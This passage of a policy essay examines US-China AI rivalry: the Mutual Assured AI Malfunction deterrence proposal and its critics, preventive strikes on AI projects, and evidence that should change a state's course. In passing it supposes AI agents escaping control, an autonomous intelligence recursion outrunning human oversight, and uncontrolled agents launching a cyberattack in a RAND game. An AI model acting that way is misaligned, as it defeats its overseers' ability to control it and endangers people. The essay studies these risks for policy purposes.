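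How much the laggard gains depends on what the leader shares. A warning that an AI agent has escaped reveals very little about how to build one. Advice on testing models reveals more, because it shows which abilities the leader considers important and how to measure them. Research that makes models more reliable can improve safety and also be commercially valuable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them easier to control and made chatbots much more useful. Selling advanced chips would help the laggard far more than any of these, and the September agreement on AI did not require Washington to sell them.

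The leading state can also lose by sharing too little. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a dangerous model that an American test would have caught, the damage might spread beyond China. Refusing to share the test would have created a risk that far outweighed the small part of the American lead it protected.

So far, the talks have not stopped Washington from tightening its controls. It restricted rented compute three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterwards that American labs had to keep their lead. China threatened countermeasures, but its leader still met Trump. This suggests both governments see some value in narrow cooperation, though Beijing may have gone ahead with the meeting mainly to prevent something worse.

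A country that feels secure in its lead may find it easier to talk. Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions about AI, but he considers an arms control treaty or a grand bargain very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump, Chinese progress that narrowed the gap could make Washington less willing to engage.

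## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

If talks fail and export controls delay a rival by only a few months, a government that fears the rival's next AI system might consider destroying it. No government has openly attacked another country's AI programme to stop it pulling ahead. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but as part of its wider conflict with the United States, so the bombing is a poor guide to whether two nuclear powers would strike each other over a training run. Theories of preventive war and the history of nuclear weapons offer better evidence.

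### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea that rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position.

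A rival would have two reasons to intervene. The leading state might build superintelligence and use it to overpower everyone else, or it might lose control of the superintelligence, which could endanger everyone, including its allies. Because of the second risk, even a government that trusted the leading state's intentions could want to stop the project.

Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is vulnerable to all of these. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain depends on a few suppliers. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would rather spend on getting ahead.

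The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter because a government that expects to lose its project before it succeeds has less reason to start. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting before the dangerous system exists. The saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison than the Cold War.

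They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and design their own successors. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people. A recursion could give one state a sudden, enormous lead, and would leave humans with little oversight of what the systems were building.

This situation could lead states to attack in panic, so the proposal includes several measures to stabilise it. States would discuss which activities they would not tolerate. They would agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that a small act of sabotage did not look like the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, to limit deaths in an attack, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. Inspections could later replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja see all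 this as a way to get through a dangerous period until states can set up something more reliable.

### The RAND critics and the reply

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal within days of its publication. Hendrycks and Khoja answered them and several other critics that September.

Rehman and colleagues doubted that even a believable threat would deter a determined state. A state that halts its AI development loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

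Whether they are right depends on what the threat covers. Suppose a state values AI dominance at 100 and expects a rival's sabotage to succeed nine times in ten, leaving it with nothing. Carrying on then has an expected value of 10. If the rival demands an end to all advanced AI work, stopping is worth nothing, so the state carries on. If the rival objects only to an intelligence recursion, the state does better to stop short of one and keep an ordinary AI programme worth, say, 20. Hendrycks and Khoja move towards this narrower kind of threat when they propose tying threats to especially risky methods, which would push a rival towards safer ones.

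They also think MAIM would be useful if the rival kept racing anyway. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions. The second benefit is doubtful, because a state with no plans for domination would also protect its data centres if another government threatened to attack them.

The RAND critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. But before other governments could accept sabotage as self-defence, they would have to agree that the project was a bid for dominance rather than an ordinary commercial project.

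Poor intelligence is a harder problem. A government might attack too early because it overestimated its rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states watching each other's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any given year that a rival is close to a recursion. If spies catch nine out of ten real cases and raise a false alarm in a tenth of the other years, about two-thirds of their alarms will be false.

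Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence, which they say would tempt badly informed governments to attack even if MAIM had never been proposed. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the race would be peaceful without MAIM. It is less convincing as a defence of MAIM itself, because a government that has prepared and promised to carry out sabotage has more ways to act on a false alarm.

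Several critics also objected that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier thresholds with more margin for error. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

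The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because a recursion would be harder to notice. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the power grid, even if nobody had agreed beforehand how much damage was too much. A recursion would happen inside a company's own computers. The company could also hand over its research to AI gradually, in which case its own staff might disagree about when the AI had gone from assisting them to working autonomously.

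Even a limited exchange of sabotage might benefit the side that was losing. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If China expected to lose the race, it might accept the destruction of its own best AI project in order to destroy America's. To deter this, Washington would have to threaten something worse than damage to Chinese AI. That would take the conflict beyond AI, whereas an escalation ladder helps only if both sides stop at one of its lower levels.

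### When leaders would be most tempted

Hendrycks and Khoja treat the urge to attack as almost unavoidable if states race for superintelligence without cooperating. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, instead examines what would make leaders more or less likely to act on that urge. Its framework has four variables.

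| Variable | An attack is more tempting if | An attack is less tempting if |
|---|---|---|
| The expected power shift | AGI quickly gives its first owner a large and lasting advantage | AI spreads slowly and others expect to catch up |
| How well prevention would work | Progress depends on a few enormous data centres | The work goes on at many well-protected sites |
| What prevention would cost | The attacker expects to avoid a general war | The attacker expects severe retaliation |
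| Whether conflict seems inevitable | The attacker expects war, or extreme demands, once its rival is stronger | The attacker thinks it can live with a stronger rival |

The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that the odds are highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to develop and adopt AGI to keep its advantage. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes this finding in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

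The first variable depends heavily on the speed of adoption. If factories and armies take years to adopt a new AI system, a country that is behind can expect to catch up before the leader has gained much from it. If AI can improve itself and spread through the armed forces very quickly, waiting looks far more dangerous. The second variable depends on how companies build AI. If AGI requires ever larger concentrations of computing power, an attacker has a few vital targets.

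The third and fourth variables explain why even frightened leaders might hold back. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might risk an attack if they expected to lose power permanently to enemies bent on destroying them, and also thought they could prevent this by force without starting a general war. Leaders would find it hard to believe they could do that against a nuclear power.

The risk of war a government would accept to stop a rival's AI programme depends heavily on what its leaders believe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that the rival would use that advantage to destroy the government's state. Together, these imply a 10% risk of destruction. An attack with a 40% chance of success would cut that risk to 6%, so attacking makes the state safer only if it carries less than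 about a 4% risk of an equally disastrous war. A more alarmed government might put the chances at 80% and 90%, which imply a 72% risk of destruction. With the same odds of a successful attack, it would accept roughly an even chance of such a war.

Clark concludes that the risk of conflict depends largely on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world. This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because officials who don't take AGI seriously may neglect its dangers, but those who do are more likely to see a reason to attack. Explaining the technology's limits, and how long it takes to turn a model into military power, would help with both problems.

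An earlier RAND paper, summarised in Argentina as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI can do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The effect probably depends on what leaders are unsure about. A government that doubts whether AGI is possible has a reason to wait, while one that is sure of the danger but doesn't know how much time is left may decide that waiting is too dangerous.

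### Who would attack whom?

*Evaluating the Risks* finds that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If the United States developed AGI first, for example, the greater danger would be an American attack on a Chinese project that was about to catch up. Most discussions imagine the opposite case, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader.

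There are plausible reasons for this. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The leader may also have better cyber weapons and defences by then, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and less harmful to the leader. But a state with the means and a motive may still not attack. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly.

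China may not want to attack even if it falls further behind. If Beijing follows the "fast follower" strategy that Mueller describes, it needs American laboratories to keep making discoveries that it can copy and put to better use. Destroying the laboratories would be counterproductive, and even minor sabotage could lead American companies to tighten their security and shut out Chinese spies. But China would lose its main reason to leave the laboratories alone if American companies kept their best systems secret, or if Chinese leaders decided that the gap had become permanent.

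Russia has less to lose from disrupting the race. Delaney points out that it may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting rival projects or stealing their models. One reason to doubt this is that Russia's nuclear forces would give it some protection against a stronger America without a war.

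AI facilities could also become targets in a war that began over something else. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's data centres to weaken its economy or to force it to back down. As Rendall and colleagues note, Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would disrupt AI development in both countries even if neither side intended that.

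### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into denial, which makes an attack less likely to succeed; punishment, which makes it more harmful to the attacker; and inducement, which makes peace more attractive.

Denial can mean defending AI facilities, concealing them, strengthening them against damage or keeping spare capacity elsewhere. These measures don't depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat. But the state pays most of the cost in advance, and the extra security and duplication can slow its own research. It also has to protect chip factories, power supplies, software and people as well as data centres, because an attacker can look for the weakest point. If an attack costs almost nothing, as some cyberattacks do, a rival may try it even when it will probably fail.

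Denial can also include striking the rival's weapons before it can use them. Mueller mentions this as a logical possibility, but warns that such a strike between the United States and China could start the major war the strategy was meant to avoid.

Deterring an attack by threatening retaliation is cheaper for a state that already has powerful armed forces. Crippling America's AI industry by force would take a large attack, and no government could carry one out anonymously or be sure of avoiding a nuclear response. The threat is much weaker against small-scale sabotage, because nobody expects nuclear retaliation for one damaged data centre and the victim may not know whom to blame. Attacks subtle enough to hide tend to do less damage, though, which limits what a rival can gain from them. Announcing an exact threshold for retaliation can make the threat more believable, but the rival then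 knows how far it can safely go.

Inducement means trying to improve the rival's prospects if it doesn't attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that went to war because its leaders saw no acceptable alternative, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. Washington might offer them access to some technology or more openness about its plans. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the rival behaves well, because a rival that has already received the whole benefit has no reason to keep its side of the bargain. He expects inducement to be more useful with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

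A state can combine the three approaches, but they can undermine each other. Sharing technology may reassure a rival but also help it attack. Building the forces needed to punish an attacker can look like preparation for war. The approaches conflict most over whether AI projects should be vulnerable to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping them exposed to sabotage, so that no state can race for dominance with impunity. Burdette and Demelash would instead make attacks harder and more expensive by spreading AI work across dispersed and protected data centres with spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience.

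Both sides have a point, and which matters more may depend on when the rival protects its data centres. Suppose sabotage has a 60% chance of success today but will have only a 20% chance once that protection is complete. A government that thinks it may one day need to attack has a reason to do so before then. This is the commitment problem again, except that the shift in power comes from physical and software defences instead of the AI itself. If the rival had protected its data centres years earlier, when nobody feared an imminent breakthrough, the government would have been much less tempted to attack.

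Companies also have to protect their systems against criminals and terrorists, whatever their government decides about deterrence. Some kinds of protection seem unlikely to alarm anyone. Mueller especially favours better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack, which would strengthen punishment without threatening a country that had done nothing. Mazarr's mix of restraint, assurances and resilience would also give a rival less reason to fear what a well-protected project was doing.

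### Two nuclear precedents

Hendrycks and colleagues support their case with American plans against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's. The United States decided not to attack China's programme, while Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Comparing these two cases shows when a government is willing to carry out an attack.

American officials considered several ways of stopping China from building an atomic bomb, including air strikes and covert sabotage. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would help or at least stand aside, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. A State Department study the following year found that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power, and that an attack would probably only delay China's nuclear programme.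 In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later.

The Americans had also misunderstood the programme. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, which they didn't think China could produce so soon. Bombing the suspected plutonium site would not have stopped the test.

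Israel had an easier target. Osirak was a single reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating, so bombing it would not spread much radiation. Iraq was fighting a war with Iran and could do little in response. Israeli leaders were also far less confident than the Americans that they could live with a nuclear-armed enemy, because a few bombs could destroy their small country. The raid wrecked the reactor, but Iraq then began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq's leaders more determined to build one.

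The risks to the attacker from a strike on American or Chinese AI would be closer to those of the strike on China's nuclear programme that Johnson decided against than to those of the strikes on Iraq in 1981 or Iran in 2025, but considerably greater. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons today. China had none when Johnson made his decision, and neither Iraq nor Iran could answer an air strike with a nuclear one.

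AI has something in common with both cases when it comes to an attack's chance of success. The largest data centres are as easy to find as Osirak, but an attacker might not know which of them mattered. A model is also much easier to save than a reactor, because its developers can keep a copy away from the building where they trained it. The chips are harder to replace, but losing them might still cause only a short delay. Frontier training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so destroying half the chips available for one would undo about six months of growth.

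China's 1964 nuclear test showed that it had a bomb. An AI project might never produce such a clear event, so a government considering an attack could keep wondering whether it still had time. It might put off the decision indefinitely, or attack on weak evidence because it feared missing its last chance.

Iran's experience is less encouraging for MAIM than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. Sanctions and sabotage did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and the attackers took about fifteen years to escalate to air strikes, against a country that had no nuclear weapons. If both sides in an AI race thought a few months could decide the outcome, each would have much less time to see whether a milder step had worked.

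Covert sabotage therefore seems a more realistic danger than an open strike on a nuclear power. It is cheaper and easier to deny, and intelligence agencies prepare for such operations even when much less is at stake. But training runs fail for ordinary technical reasons too, so a government might never detect real sabotage, or might blame its rival for an accident if it was expecting sabotage.

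## What evidence should make a state change course?

A government that chooses a posture on today's evidence may have to change it within months, perhaps during a crisis. It can prepare by deciding in advance which observations, or triggers, will make it reconsider or change its posture. To choose useful triggers, it has to know which facts its current posture depends on.

### Which conditions favour which posture

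*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government. They think most confident advice about AI depends on unstated answers to three questions. Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence, or will progress level off for a long time, leaving systems superb at some tasks and poor at others? Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly? And is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate American advances and sell them cheaply?

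The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds. The table summarises their advice to Washington in each world and lists the posture closest to that advice.

| AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice to Washington | Closest posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | Hard | Races | Enforce the strictest possible export controls, consider a crash programme and explore mutual restraint | Containment, with talks about losing control of AI |
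| Accelerates | Hard | Doesn't race | Guard models and chips, and slow down if safety requires it | Restraint and reassurance |
| Accelerates | Easy | Races | Stay at the frontier while preparing the country for AI-enabled attacks | Hedging, with cooperation against terrorists |
| Accelerates | Easy | Doesn't race | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or to block others | Hedging or containment |
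| Levels off | Hard | Races | Fund long-term research, adopt AI quickly and keep export controls | Containment and hedging |
| Levels off | Hard | Doesn't race | Concentrate on safety and useful applications | Light engagement |
| Levels off | Easy | Races | Spread American systems abroad and expect little from export controls | Commercial competition |
| Levels off | Easy | Doesn't race | Make American and allied systems the world's default | Commercial competition |

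Containment makes most sense when catching up is hard, because denying a rival chips achieves little if it can get the same abilities another way. Sullivan and Feldman add that the reason catching up is easy also matters. If China had good chips of its own, American controls would be nearly useless. If China relied on distillation or theft, the controls could still delay it somewhat.

For the country behind, the same answers lead to different choices. If copying is easy, it can follow quickly and put the savings into adoption. If copying is hard but progress levels off, it has time to catch up slowly. Its worst case is rapid progress that it can't copy, because its bargaining position then weakens every month. That gives it the strongest reason to seek an early agreement, but also the strongest temptation to try sabotage. The leader would face a similar temptation then. Sullivan and Feldman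 expect that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from doing the same.

The three answers also affect each other. Sullivan and Feldman think China would probably start racing immediately if America built superintelligence. Tighter export controls make it harder for China to catch up, but they could also make it more likely to race.

China's behaviour doesn't currently fit either answer neatly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley.

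Analysts disagree about whether a government should commit to one forecast. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, divides them into sprinters, who expect AGI soon, marathoners, who expect AI to spread gradually from sector to sector, and sceptics, who see a resemblance to the dot-com bubble. He wants America's near-term strategy to follow one of the three views. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* sides with the marathoners and plans for AI to spread through the economy. Sullivan and Feldman would instead use the most likely scenario as a base case, then check how each policy would fare in the most dangerous scenarios. They prefer policies that work in several scenarios or that a government can reverse.

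This means keeping track of probabilities. Suppose officials estimate a 30% chance that progress accelerates, a 50% chance that catching up is hard and a 60% chance that China races. If these are independent, the scenario in the table's top row has a 9% chance. If new evidence then raises the chance of faster progress to 60%, the scenario's chance doubles to 18%. But faster progress would also make China more likely to race. If the chance of China racing rises to 90%, the scenario's chance becomes 27%, triple the original estimate.

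A state also has to decide what it is trying to achieve. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, argue that a plan for AI technology is not yet a national strategy, and they describe six archetypal strategies. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary that ChatGPT wrote, gives their goals as follows:

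- keeping America's lead in AI technology
- spreading AI through the American economy
- making America the hub of the world's AI networks
- making AI safe at home
- sharing the benefits among Americans
- sharing the benefits with the rest of the world

A state's goals are distinct from its postures, and the same evidence can matter for one goal and not for another. A jump in foreign downloads of Chinese models would be bad news for a government that wanted America to be the world's AI hub, but it would be weak evidence of who had the best model. Containment helps most with technological leadership, but it can hurt the effort to become a hub because foreign customers who fear losing access may buy elsewhere.

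Mazarr and Agachi also look for "no-regret" steps that would be worth taking in any future, such as the resilience measures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. A government doesn't need a trigger for these steps, but it does for measures that are expensive, provocative or hard to undo.

### The size of the gap and its rate of change

The most obvious evidence for changing course is the size of the capability gap. Governments can already measure it with tests and published indexes, and CNAS wants Washington to develop a technically sophisticated way to track performance thresholds and the inputs to AGI. A state that fell further behind than its defences could withstand might move money from copying its rival to protecting its own networks. A leading state that was losing its advantage might improve security at its laboratories.

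A trigger based on the follower's lag can go off just because of when the lag is measured. Kimi K3's lag grew from about four months to six over the summer of 2026 without any new breakthrough. A government that had set its trigger at five months would have changed course because of the normal interval between releases. Comparing the lag only on days when the follower releases a flagship model would avoid this.

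A government can also misread evidence that its own policy produced. Suppose Washington promised to relax chip controls once its lead passed twelve months. If the controls caused the lead to grow that much, Washington would have to relax them because they had worked, and the lead might then shrink again.

It isn't clear whether a leader should engage more or less with its rival as the gap narrows. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay about American policy after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, draws on nuclear history to argue that serious talks about governing AI won't be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. On that view, a smaller gap is a reason for more engagement. But Kyle Chan's point about Trump was that confidence in a large lead makes it easier to talk. Perhaps a large lead makes the leader more willing to talk, while its rival is more willing to accept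 limits once it has caught up.

How fast the gap is growing or shrinking helps answer two of Sullivan and Feldman's questions more directly. They want intelligence agencies to track how fast the frontier is advancing, how quickly others replicate new capabilities, and how Chinese investment is shifting. If Chinese laboratories took nine months to match one American breakthrough, six to match the next and three the one after, the United States would have good reason to rely less on containment and more on resilience. If the delays grew, China would have reason to choose hedges that work even when it is far behind.

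Evidence that AI progress is slowing should also count. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect scaling laws to hold, meaning that models will keep improving at predictable rates as developers increase data, compute and model size. If several much larger training runs in a row brought smaller gains than the laws predict, a government could treat a plateau as more likely and shift some spending from frontier development to adoption.

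A single model release is weak evidence of a trend in either direction. Scores can also shift because testers changed their methods. A sensible rule would require the same change in two or three successive models on unchanged tests.

### Automated research and dangerous capabilities

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter a fully autonomous "intelligence recursion", but others want governments to look for earlier signs that AI is taking over AI research. In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, held a forum in the US Capitol. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants discussed what might signal a move towards more general and autonomous systems.

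A government could ask its own companies how much research their AI does without supervision, but it would have to rely on indirect signs to judge a rival's. For example, a rival laboratory might start using far more of its compute internally, or improve its models much faster without hiring more researchers. Such signs could justify urgent talks, tighter security and a shift towards hedges that don't depend on keeping up with the rival. Critics fault sabotage threats for lacking a clear threshold, but that matters less here because a state can take all these steps on rough evidence.

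A large share of AI-written code doesn't prove that an explosion in capability has begun, because other steps can still limit how fast research goes. If a project spends half its time on human work and half waiting for training runs to finish, AI that did all the human work instantly would only double the project's speed.

CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. But the phases could blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at one observable moment, so "the rival has AGI" is a poor trigger for changing course. CNAS still wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which could at least show how much officials would have to guess. It also wants Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

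Specific dangerous capabilities are easier to test. *Before parity* proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses a clearly defined threshold above the current state of the art. The period is clearly meant to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before such abilities spread. Beijing would promise the same restraint if a Chinese model overtook the American ones. The essay calls the wider strategy restrained advantage and conditional cooperation, meaning that the United States would neither rush to exploit a temporary lead nor cooperate too soon.

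The length of the period should depend partly on the capability gap. China Books Review cites Anthropic's founder's view that Chinese and open-source developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months. If defenders needed eight months to repair the most important systems, they would finish four months early if matching Mythos took twelve months, but two months late if it took six.

The leader's defenders would benefit most from such a pause, since they could use the new model to look for flaws. China would gain from their repairs to software used worldwide, but those repairs wouldn't cover software used only in China. The essay therefore suggests letting important Chinese companies test their code with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and limit each company's use of the model. This might make the pause more attractive to Beijing, but Chinese companies would have to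 show their code to an American firm that works with the American government. The proposal also leaves open who would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Simple tests of AI capabilities may no longer be enough to decide whether a state should change course. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people in offensive cyber operations and found that AI capabilities now exceed the simpler settings used in earlier tests, so evaluators need realistic exercises against active defenders. These exercises cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Two governments could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold for changing course.

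Skill at hacking also doesn't translate directly into national power. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly served tactical purposes and fallen short of strategic expectations. He expects AI to change some of the reasons for this more than others. A test result showing dangerous hacking ability is a good reason to repair networks and restrict access to the model, but on its own it is weak evidence that the rival would win a war.

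### Military fielding, secrecy and hostile use

The remaining triggers concern what a rival does with its AI. One is military fielding, in which armed forces put a system into regular service. Outsiders can look for evidence of this in contracts, exercises and military writing. RAND (2026) studied the Chinese military this way, using over a hundred articles published between early 2024 and mid-2025 in journals with ties to the military, as well as senior officers' public statements and press coverage.

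This kind of research can show what officers want from AI and which problems worry them. It is weaker evidence of what their units can do, because authors may describe plans as if they were achievements, and the most important systems may never appear in print. Contracts are better evidence, but an army can buy software that its soldiers hardly use. Repeated use in large exercises would be more convincing.

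A rival's deployment of AI in a military system justifies a narrower response than a general lead in AI does. If a rival put AI into its air defences, for example, a state could work on ways to counter it and ask for talks about accidents. Banning chip sales to the rival's hospitals would not affect the air defences.

New secrecy is much harder to interpret. A laboratory might stop publishing research, delay a release or keep its best model for internal use, and its government might restrict researchers' travel. Any of these could mean that the laboratory had made a breakthrough or that it was being careful. Mahmood (2026) says in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies have stopped giving the public their best models because the models are so capable at cyberattack. To officials in Beijing, this precaution could look like the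 start of a secret weapons programme.

The same ambiguity would apply if China nationalised its laboratories, which *Before parity* describes as more likely than nationalisation in the United States. Nationalisation would concentrate talent and tighten the government's control, but the essay also predicts that it would destroy the relatively free environment that has helped Chinese companies progress. A foreign government could mistake it for preparation for a sprint when it was slowing China down. Secrecy is therefore a reason to ask questions, collect more intelligence and perhaps propose notifications of large training runs, but it can't justify much more without other evidence.

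Hostile use seems to be clearer evidence, but only if a government defines it carefully. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked 67 forecasters whether an AI-enabled cyberattack would significantly disrupt critical national infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. The attack counted only if investigators attributed it to a state. This definition excludes ordinary crime, failed attacks and espionage that causes no disruption. A government could use a similar definition as a trigger for changing course, though it would need to say how much disruption counts as significant and whose attribution it would accept.

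A rival state may not be responsible for an attack that uses one of its country's AI models. In a June 2026 analysis, CNAS distinguishes between the Chinese state using AI systems directly and Chinese systems spreading worldwide through open-weight releases and low prices. A criminal in a third country could download a Chinese model and attack an American hospital without Beijing knowing. Sanctions on the Chinese government would make sense if it had carried out the attack itself. If a criminal had, Washington might do better to repair its networks and ask Beijing to withhold the most dangerous weights.

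A state can respond in many ways short of force. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers questions to help officials choose among private-sector, diplomatic, law-enforcement, financial, commercial, intelligence and military measures. A government that had worked through these questions beforehand would be less likely to choose whichever measure was easiest to order.

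A rival's conduct can also be a reason to relax. *Before parity* proposes tying deeper engagement to measurable changes in China's behaviour in cyberspace, citing its record of large-scale espionage and of placing cyberweapons in other countries' systems in advance. For example, Washington could count the Chinese intrusions it found in power and water networks and widen the talks if the number stayed low. But the number could also fall because intruders had become better at hiding, or rise because defenders had started looking harder.

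The condition could also delay talks when both countries need them most. The essay itself warns that China has more incentive to attempt sabotage the further behind it believes it is. It seems wiser to keep basic crisis communication unconditional and attach conditions to more generous forms of cooperation, such as access to powerful models.

### How officials reacted in exercises

RAND has tested how people respond to evidence of this kind in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so runs averaged about 13 players. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots.

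Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of the game Two Moonshots, in which players advised the American president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company, which claimed to have passed a threshold for AGI, asked for direct government support.

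The players couldn't easily check the technical claims behind either piece of news. A spending decision doesn't prove that a twelve-month deadline is realistic, and a company asking for help has a reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and saw a chance to help laboratories by giving them sensitive or even classified data.

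Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. How much time players thought they had also depended on how they defined AGI.

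The same reports therefore led to opposite recommendations. The aggressive recommendations rest on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. Graylin questions this belief in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* and warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding could lead to an outcome far worse than the threat it was meant to address.

Six runs can't show how often real officials would react in these ways. RAND didn't assign beliefs to players at random, so those who believed in a first-mover advantage may have differed in other ways, such as their willingness to take risks. And because everyone advised the American president, the runs couldn't test how Chinese leaders would respond. The exercise does suggest that a government should settle what it believes about first-mover advantage before it sets its triggers, because otherwise its advisers may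 agree that a trigger has been met but still disagree about what to do.

In all four runs of the game in Robot Insurgency, players faced a massive cyberattack whose source the government couldn't identify. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Smith and colleagues found that players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A trigger such as "respond to a major AI-enabled attack" would not have helped them choose among those responses.

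RAND has since used the format in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

### Triggers for an imagined state

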